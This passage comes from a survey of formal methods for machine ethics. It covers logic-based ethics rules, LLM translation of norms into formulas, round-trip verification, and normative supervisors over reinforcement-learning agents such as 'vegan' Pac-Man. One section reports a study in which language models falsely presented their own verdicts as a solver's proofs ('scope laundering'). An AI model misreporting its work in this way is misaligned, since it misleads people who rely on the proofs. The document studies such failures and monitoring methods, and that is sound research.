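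The rule after the first case is absurd, but the second case corrects it. The fourth case is more worrying. Dyoub and colleagues wanted the chatbot to learn that evoking fear or sadness to manipulate customers is unethical, but the program learns from the trainer's label that exploiting emotions is acceptable on its own. The resulting rule permits a frightening sales pitch as long as it is true and supported by evidence.

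The designers also decide in advance which properties a rule may mention, which in this experiment were lack of evidence, false belief and exploitation of emotions. The program therefore could not learn that a pitch is worse when the customer is a child, however many cases it was given. Learning reduces the experts' work, but they still have to choose the properties and judge the cases.

A later prototype asks an expert for help when its rules run out. Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, built a monitor that checks the answers of customer service agents, human or artificial. If no rule covers an answer, an expert labels it and the program learns a new rule. One of the learned rules is:

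```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

If a customer asks about a product's features and the agent replies that the product is environmentally friendly, the program flags the answer unless someone has recorded that the slogan is relevant. Missing information therefore counts against the answer, although it counted in favour of the action in the ban on killing.

Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on only a very small set of examples because they could not find a large enough collection of judged cases. Law has many more judged cases, and *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a tool for learning from legal decisions.

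### Translating text with a language model

A language model can turn sentences into formulas without any judged cases. In their comparison of four logics, published in January 2026, Farjami and colleagues tested this approach on a dataset called BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning). Each example has a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation of how one leads to the other. One of them, slightly shortened, is:

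- *Premise*: A patient refuses a simple and life-saving treatment. She is severely confused because of a high fever. You should respect others' autonomy, and promoting their wellbeing is good.
- *Explanation*: Her refusal would normally be a reason not to treat her, and the benefit is a reason to treat her. But she was not mentally competent when she refused, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision. Only the reason to treat her remains.
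- *Hypothesis*: You ought to give this treatment.

The system processes each example in four steps:

1. A language model translates the premise, explanation and hypothesis into formulas.
2. The system checks the syntax of the formulas and the consistency of the premises.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the hypothesis from the premise and the explanation.
4. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation. The system can repeat this up to three times.

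BENR's 103 examples include 47 on bioethics. Of these, 13 are about euthanasia and 10 are about conflicts between moral principles. The other 56 examples cover classical logic, commonsense reasoning, default assumptions, and the relations between words such as "must" and "may".

KD is another name for standard deontic logic. The table gives percentages, with the language model GPT-4o before the slash and a second model, DeepSeek-V1, after it:

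| Logic | Proofs found, all 103 examples | Commonsense (10 examples) | Bioethics (47 examples) | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 40 / 43 | 80 / 90 | 13 / 15 | 2.9 / 3.9 |
| KD | 78 / 77 | 50 / 70 | 77 / 68 | 1.9 / 7.8 |
| System E | 51 / 60 | 60 / 70 | 38 / 53 | 12.6 / 16.5 |
| Carmo and Jones | 75 / 61 | 50 / 40 | 83 / 66 | 5.8 / 19.4 |

GPT-4o with KD had the best overall result, 77.67%. First-order logic did best on commonsense examples, though this result is less secure because it rests on ten examples. It did very badly on bioethics, where it has no built-in connection between a moral reason and an obligation. The two conditional logics, system E and Carmo and Jones's, had higher syntax-error rates, presumably because their notation is harder. Even so, GPT-4o found slightly more bioethical proofs with Carmo and Jones's logic (39) than with KD (36).

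In the case of the feverish patient, only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a proof. The first attempt failed because nothing in the explanation connected the remaining reason to an obligation to treat. The proof succeeded after GPT-4o added that if a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing through life-saving treatment takes precedence.

However, the added sentence is a new and sweeping moral principle. If the patient had signed a refusal of this treatment years earlier, when she was well, the principle would still favour treating her, because her feverish refusal would still not be autonomous. Isabelle can verify that the principle closes the gap in the proof, but not that a doctor should accept it. Farjami and colleagues did not evaluate whether people would find such revisions natural. Their success rate counts completed proofs, and each example comes with a verdict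 that its explanation is meant to support, so the rate does not measure how often the system would prove a verdict it should reject.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1 have both been superseded, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. Later studies use newer models on legal texts instead of ethical arguments, and focus on whether the translations are correct.

### A valid proof from a mistranslated norm

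LogiKEy's designers can prove that their embedding of a logic is faithful because both sides of the translation have exact definitions. English sentences have no such definitions, so nobody can give a similar proof for a translation from English into logic. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) states the problem: "Formal systems guarantee proof validity, but not translation faithfulness."

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with clauses from real confidentiality agreements. A program had to decide whether a clause implies a claim, contradicts it, or leaves it open. One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Strictly, this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When Wang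 and colleagues relabelled several hundred examples by this strict standard, 71 changed from "implied" to "left open".

A translator therefore has to make unstated assumptions explicit without inventing any. The language models left out assumptions that the proofs needed and added content that the source text did not contain. In translating a clause about returning documents, for example, one model added permissions and surviving obligations.

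Wang and colleagues compared five models' direct answers with the answers the Z3 solver derived from the models' formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 63.1% of cases when answering directly and 74.5% with Z3, but the other four models did worse with the solver. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 45.3%, partly because nearly a quarter of its programs were still unusable after three rounds of repair.

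The models were often more accurate when they wrote the formulas and then reported a verdict themselves, with Claude reaching 83.0%. But they frequently presented a verdict as the solver's when the solver had left the question open. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding its invalid programs. An ethical reasoner that relied on such reports would offer proofs that do not exist, so its designers need to run the solver themselves.

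#### Testing a translation by reversing it

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a way to test the translation of rules into formulas without a known correct formula for comparison. A language model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model identifies the faulty step and tries to repair it.

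They applied the test to Texas statutes on traffic and wildlife. With Claude Opus 4.6, 45% of the 150 traffic rules passed at first and 85% passed after up to three repairs. The best results came when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude located the errors, with 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passing. The increases after repair overstate the improvement in the translations, because repairing the second or third step leaves the original formula unchanged.

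Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model drops a condition in the first step:

```
rule:            The robot may share a patient's record if she agrees.
first formula:   patient(x) → P share(x)
back in English: The robot may share any patient's record.
second formula:  patient(x) → P share(x)
```

The formulas match, even though the patient's consent has disappeared. To catch such errors, Amrollahi and colleagues had another language model compare the original rule with the English version of the formula. Across all their experiments, it classed the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that had passed the round-trip check and 29% of those that had failed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a formula is faithful to the rule, but far from conclusive. The 16% figure is uncertain because the comparison model is unreliable on legal text.

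Twenty-six rules could not be repaired by any method. Many contained exceptions, nested combinations of "and" and "or", or limits that depend on another quantity. Exceptions are a particular concern for ethics. For some of these rules, the English version restated an exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed its meaning.

The method also needs people to draft and check a fixed vocabulary, which had close to 200 predicates in this study. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that even formulas that pass need expert review before they are used in safety-critical systems.

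#### Other ways to measure faithfulness

In mathematics, researchers often have one language model translate a formula back into English and another judge whether the result matches the original. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reproduces an accuracy of 97% obtained this way but advises against trusting such figures, because no automated system can verify a translation with high certainty. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* supports this warning. In its study of two models on 303 problems, the model judge caught obvious fabrications but missed subtler changes, such as an altered premise or a substituted predicate. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses exact tools where possible, for example to check that a proof assistant accepts a formula, and leaves only the question of meaning to model judges and human reviewers.

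People can review a translation without rereading every formula. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "left open" into "implied" or "contradicted", and that a lawyer could then accept or reject them. In the confidentiality example, the program would prompt the lawyer to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. With the feverish patient, the same procedure would have let a doctor reject GPT-4o's new principle before it became part of the proof. But the procedure finds only missing assumptions, so if the translation has dropped a condition, the proof succeeds and the program flags nothing for review.

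### Principles in ordinary language

AI developers also write principles for their language models, using ordinary language and not translating them into logic. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, and both companies use these texts in training.

The main advantage of stating principles in English is that they cover more cases. "Do not mislead customers" applies to invented testimonials, distorted charts and tricks that nobody has thought of yet. The rule that Dyoub and colleagues' program learned covers only unsupported claims and false beliefs, so it would allow a true but misleading chart. A model given the principle in English can also classify the frightening sales pitch as manipulation, even if nobody has defined a predicate for it.

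Ordinary language is less precise than formal rules, and careful readers often disagree about what it implies. In Wang and colleagues' study, two annotators working from written guidelines gave the same label to only 81% of the contract examples. A language model has to interpret a principle each time it applies it, and may interpret it differently when a user rephrases the request. A solver applying a formal rule reaches the same conclusion from the same facts every time.

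Formal rules are also easier to check. A designer can prove that no answer marked as spreading a false belief will count as acceptable, however many answers there are. If the designer changes a rule, the solver can reapply it to old cases and list the verdicts that change. A developer who changes a sentence in an English document has to test the model on sample conversations, and good results there don't guarantee good results in other conversations.

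The proof about false beliefs holds only if someone labels each answer correctly. To decide whether an answer spreads a false belief, a person or a language model must make much the same judgement as in applying the English principle. The formal rule therefore helps most when the facts are easy to establish, such as whether a patient has signed a consent form or whether a dose exceeds a limit. The rule adds little precision when most of the difficulty is in choosing the label, as in deciding whether a sales pitch exploits someone's fears.

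## Using the ethical reasoner in a running system

During design, a person can decide whether a sales pitch exploits someone's fears or whether a patient has consented. A running system has to make these judgments itself, often in a fraction of a second, before its reasoner can apply any rule.

### The path of one action

Suppose a care robot finds that a resident called Ann has fallen, and its planner proposes to send a video clip to her daughter. The robot has one norm: it may not share images of a resident without her consent, unless this is necessary to prevent serious harm. The proposal goes through five steps, each of which can fail:

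| Step | In Ann's case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The planner proposes an action | Send the clip to the daughter | The proposal omits an effect: the clip also shows Ann's roommate |
| Sensors and databases supply facts | The camera identifies Ann, and her file contains a consent form | The camera has confused two residents, or Ann has withdrawn her consent |
| The system translates the facts into the terms of the norm | The form counts as "consent" | The form covers doctors but not relatives |
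| The reasoner applies the norm | Sharing is permissible | A norm is missing, or the reasoner runs out of time |
| The system acts, chooses again or asks a person | It sends the clip | There is no other plan, nobody answers, or the facts have changed since the check |

Three of these steps come before the reasoner starts, so even a perfect logic cannot correct the mistakes made there.

In LogiKEy's architecture, Benzmüller and colleagues require an assessment of at least the actions "considered most critical". Skipping the others saves time, but another component must then decide which actions are critical. A robot that treated sending files as routine would never submit Ann's clip to the reasoner.

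### Proof in advance and checks during operation

Designers can prove that a program obeys its norms before anyone uses it, or have the system check its own behaviour as it runs. Mermet and Simon give an example of advance proof in which a program controls the traffic light on a main road. One rule forbids a green light there while the light on the crossing road is green or orange. Another requires the main road's light to be green at all times, because that road has priority. The rule against accidents ranks higher, so their method produces two requirements:

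```
other light green or orange  →  main light orange or red
other light red              →  main light green
```

If a prover shows that the program meets both requirements, no further check is necessary at the crossroads. But the proof concerns the colour the program has stored for the other light. If a faulty sensor reports red while the crossing traffic has green, the program turns the main light green and still meets both.

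A proof made in advance can also become outdated if the agent learns. Costantini therefore proposes that agents monitor themselves. In her method, the designer specifies which events trigger a check, which property should hold over a period of time, and, optionally, how to repair a violation. After every message, the care robot could check that the recipient is on the resident's contact list, and alert the staff if not. A repair can even replace one of the agent's software components.

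The agent suspends its other activities during such a check, so the designer has to limit how often checks run. Some violations also cannot be repaired, such as when a stranger has already watched the clip. Costantini recommends using both methods but points out that each examines only the properties a designer thought to specify.

### The verified choice of an unmanned aircraft

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, extended an unmanned aircraft's control program so that it can execute the most ethical plan it has. They developed the idea into a general framework in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). A *rational agent* at the top level of such a system reasons with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, while other software handles the flying. The agent follows an ethical policy and ranks its plans by which principles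 they violate.

If the aircraft loses power, it might have to come down on a busy road, in a field of cattle or on an empty warehouse. These plans respectively violate principles against endangering people, harming animals and damaging property. If the policy ranks the principles in that order of importance, the agent chooses the warehouse. The policy must also specify whether several minor violations can outweigh a serious one, as in the problem of the doctor and the chocolates.

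Dennis and colleagues proved that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs", so it does something unethical only when it has no better plan. The guarantee covers what the agent tries to do and why, which suits an aircraft whose sensors nobody can fully trust. It would still hold if the agent believed the warehouse was empty when thirty people were working inside, or if the aircraft could have glided to a lake but had no plan for landing on water.

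The proof also takes the policy as given. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* argues that designers cannot guarantee that a system is correct just by asking stakeholders for their values, and calls for a more systematic account of what such a system should be checked for.

### A supervisor over a learned policy

Many machines have no explicit plans to rank. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which action tends to earn the most reward in each situation. The result, called a *policy*, contains no principles that a designer could inspect or replace. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) leave the policy unchanged and place a *normative supervisor* in front of it.

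Neufeld and colleagues tested their approach on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells, collecting 97 food pellets and avoiding two ghosts, one blue and one orange. After he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" for a while and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a norm that forbids eating ghosts and called this version "vegan" Pac-Man.

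At every move, the supervisor receives the positions of the characters, whether the ghosts are scared, and the moves available. It translates these into facts and rules for SPINdle, the defeasible reasoner, and removes each move that SPINdle classifies as forbidden. The policy then selects the highest-ranked move from the rest. The designers can therefore change the norms without retraining the policy.

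The table gives results for a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts, over 1,000 games for each set of norms:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no supervisor) | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts, and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
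| Eat no ghosts, and keep out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the vegan norm, the number of ghosts eaten in 1,000 games fell from about 1,740 to 43, and Pac-Man won almost as often. But the game is an easy test. Neufeld and colleagues also trained a policy that could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and so learned to avoid both. Without a supervisor, it ate 67 ghosts in 1,000 games and scored about the same as the supervised hunter. An earlier agent that learned the vegan restriction during training ate 0.03 ghosts per game, though over only 100 games. The supervisor's main advantages over these agents are that its norms are easy to replace and that it records why it ruled out each move.

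Small tests can mislead here. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the first version of the work, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues reported that the supervised hunter ate no ghosts in 100 games. At the later rate, one would expect about four.

### When every move breaks a rule

Most of the remaining violations occurred when the two ghosts trapped Pac-Man between them. Neufeld and colleagues prove that only two kinds of position leave him with no permissible move, this one and a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

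The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it assumes that Pac-Man ought to make that move and subtracts the number of rules SPINdle overrides from the number it applies. The supervisor passes the moves with the highest score to the policy. If two moves tie, the policy decides which ghost to eat, although it learned to play in a game where eating ghosts earned points.

A contrary-to-duty norm can determine part of this decision. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must be standing still when he does. They replayed a recorded position with one ghost directly to his east and another around a corner to the northwest. The supervisor now recommended only stopping, because moving would have broken both norms.

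The supervisor saves a report of each such position, and designers can use the reports to write further norms. In one reported case, Pac-Man ate a ghost without breaking any rule. He and an unscared ghost entered a power pellet's cell at the same moment, and the game made the ghost scared before working out who ate whom. The move was permissible on the facts available when the supervisor checked it. The proof about the two kinds of position doesn't cover this case, because it concerns only moves that the norms forbid.

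To prevent such cases, the designers added a norm against entering dangerous cells when a ghost is near. In the 100-game test, the number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one to none. But a better-trained policy ate none in 1,000 games without the norm, so it is unclear how much the norm helped.

### What caution costs

The last two rows of the table show the effect of more cautious norms. Pac-Man can win without touching a power pellet, yet he won only 13.9% of games when the norms kept him off them. This is partly because the policy doesn't account for the supervisor. It keeps recommending the forbidden direction, and if its second-ranked action is to stop, Pac-Man stands still until a ghost kills him. When the norms closed off whole areas that contained food, he couldn't win at all.

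A care robot with a similar design might wait outside a room it is not allowed to enter while its patient needs help elsewhere. The supervisor also evaluates only one move at a time, so it cannot keep Pac-Man out of a corridor that will become a trap three moves later. Someone would have to write a norm about that corridor.

Teaching the agent the norms is one way to make it plan around them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor during both training and play, but on a miniature game with one ghost, because its learning method could not handle the full maze. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) trains agents to minimise penalties for violating norms, including contrary-to-duty norms and norms with exceptions or time limits. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through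 Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) analyses and extends the training techniques that use the supervisor.

The norms can also affect what a policy learns in training. In one variant, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any ghost once he had broken the ban. He broke it in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the higher rate of violations to the extra points, which taught the policy to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation.

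### The same job in answer set programming

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, replaced SPINdle with an answer set program. They write each obligation as a *weak constraint*, which the solver may violate at a cost. One of their examples is a parent who has promised to meet a friend for dinner when her child needs to go to hospital. In simplified form:

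```
:~ not obligatory(help), emergency.   [1:3]
:~ not obligatory(meet).              [1:2]
```

The last number in each line is the level of importance. The solver keeps the answer sets with the lowest penalty at the highest level, and only then compares them at the next level down. The parent cannot do both, so she ought to help her child. With this encoding, the solver finds the least bad option as part of its ordinary computation.

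In the vegan game, the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds, and Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of 43, a difference small enough to be chance. Hatschka and colleagues also report that Pac-Man ate fewer blue ghosts when only those were off limits, 0.001 per game against 0.01 with the original supervisor. However, the 0.01 matches the original supervisor's early 100-game test, and its rate in its own 1,000-game test was 0.00, so the evidence for an improvement is mainly the shorter running time.

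One reported limitation, which matters more for care robots than for games, is that someone has to work out in advance all the cases an instruction covers, or connect the program to a planner that can. For example, a robot told to "See to it that the child stays dry" must avoid pouring water on the child and also keep the child indoors when rain is coming. Even the game's ban on eating ghosts needed many constraints.

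### Turning measurements into moral terms

The vegan norm refers to eating, but Pac-Man can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. Neufeld and colleagues connect the two with *constitutive norms*, which are rules for what counts as what. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within one step of the cell to the north. More abstract duties need longer chains of rules. In the one-ghost version, the duty is to be benevolent. Under one rule, eating a person is not benevolent, and more rules connect this to ghosts and directions.

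These chains work because the program knows exactly where everyone is, but it can't measure consent in the same way. For Ann's clip, a chain might run from a signed form to consent, provided that the form names the recipient, covers video and is still in force. Each condition is easy to check if the care home keeps its forms as structured records. Consent is much harder to establish if Ann once told a nurse, "Tell my daughter if anything happens." A person would take that as permission to telephone her daughter, but perhaps not to send a video of Ann on the floor.

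Whether an option causes "serious harm" depends on its future effects as well as on the records. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) discusses a robot *governor* with a "consequence engine", which predicts each option's outcome before the governor selects one. This supplies effects that the planner left out, but a wrong prediction can make the verdict wrong. Mermet and Simon describe a decision process that gives each option a value for safety and executes the safest. They object that this process applies ethics only when the agent is already choosing between actions.

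#### Uncertain facts

The Pac-Man supervisor handles uncertainty by treating any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as if it did. This cautious default is simple and probably accounts for much of the low violation rate. But it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a near certainty. The supervisor also ignores likelihood when it counts rules to choose the lesser evil.

Probabilities would allow finer distinctions. HERA's method for handling the robot's uncertainty about whether people value cake could also handle uncertain facts. If the robot is 95% sure that Ann has consented, it is 95% sure that sharing is permissible.

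Someone then has to choose how sure is sure enough. If *p* is the probability of consent, *b* the benefit of sharing with consent and *c* the cost of sharing without it, sharing has a positive expected value when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

If the breach is nine times as bad as the benefit is good, the probability of consent, *p*, must exceed 0.9. This threshold depends on arbitrary weights, as in the doctor's case. It also allows a steady rate of violations. A robot that shares 100 clips, each with a 95% chance of consent, will wrong about five people on average.

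#### Limited time

SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97, to check the moves in the vegan game. It was slower when no move was permissible, taking 45.6 milliseconds on average and up to 114 to find the lesser evil. A car at 100 km/h travels about 3 centimetres in 1.1 milliseconds and about 3 metres in 114 milliseconds.

The Pac-Man times are short partly because the theory rarely exceeded 50 rules and there were at most five moves to check. SPINdle's running time also grows only in proportion to the size of the theory, unlike that of provers for higher-order logic.

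Working out the verdicts beforehand avoids the delay. In *shielding*, before the agent starts to operate, a program computes from a formal specification which moves would lead to unsafe states. The agent then looks up the answer. Neufeld and colleagues chose to compute their verdicts during play so that designers could change the norms at any time. They also object that the temporal logic behind shielding cannot properly express duties that arise from a violation. A table of verdicts also grows quickly. The small Pac-Man maze allows up to 220 × 220 × 220 arrangements of three characters, or more than 10 million, and the possible states of a hospital ward cannot be listed this way at all.

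#### Actions without a name

A supervisor that removes forbidden actions allows any action its norms do not mention. Suppose a software update enables the care robot to unlock doors. If no rule defines what unlocking a door counts as, the robot may let a confused resident out into traffic without violating a norm. Blocking every action that no rule covers would be safer here, but it would also stop the robot from unlocking a door during a fire.

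Asking a person is a sensible compromise for actions that are both new and slow. Costantini wants agents that identify new objectives to tell their users, which would give staff a chance to add a norm before the robot acts on those objectives.

The form of the proposal also affects how easily a reasoner can check it. If a language model acts by calling software tools, a call to issue a refund has separate fields for the customer and the amount. To apply a rule that refunds above a limit require a manager's approval, the reasoner needs only those fields and a record of the approval. If the tool instead sends an email, the fields show who receives it, but a frightening sales pitch in the message is still difficult to label.

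### From the game to the ward

These systems have reached different stages, but the published tests described here took place in software. The aircraft agent is a prototype whose choice of plan has been verified. The supervisor and its answer set version were tested in a simulated game. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) check before deployment whether a learned policy has the right obligations, and can modify the policy if it doesn't. They illustrate this on toy grids and on simplified models of neural policies. The learning agents that Alcaraz studied drove simulated taxis.

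The game results are fairly good evidence that a reasoner with a small rulebook can run fast enough to check every move. They are much weaker evidence of how often a robot would obey its norms on a ward, because the Pac-Man program reads the ghosts' positions directly from the game and never mistakes one for the other. A trial in a care home would have to measure what the game leaves out, such as how often the robot misidentifies a resident, misreads a consent form, or interrupts a nurse who is too busy to answer its question.
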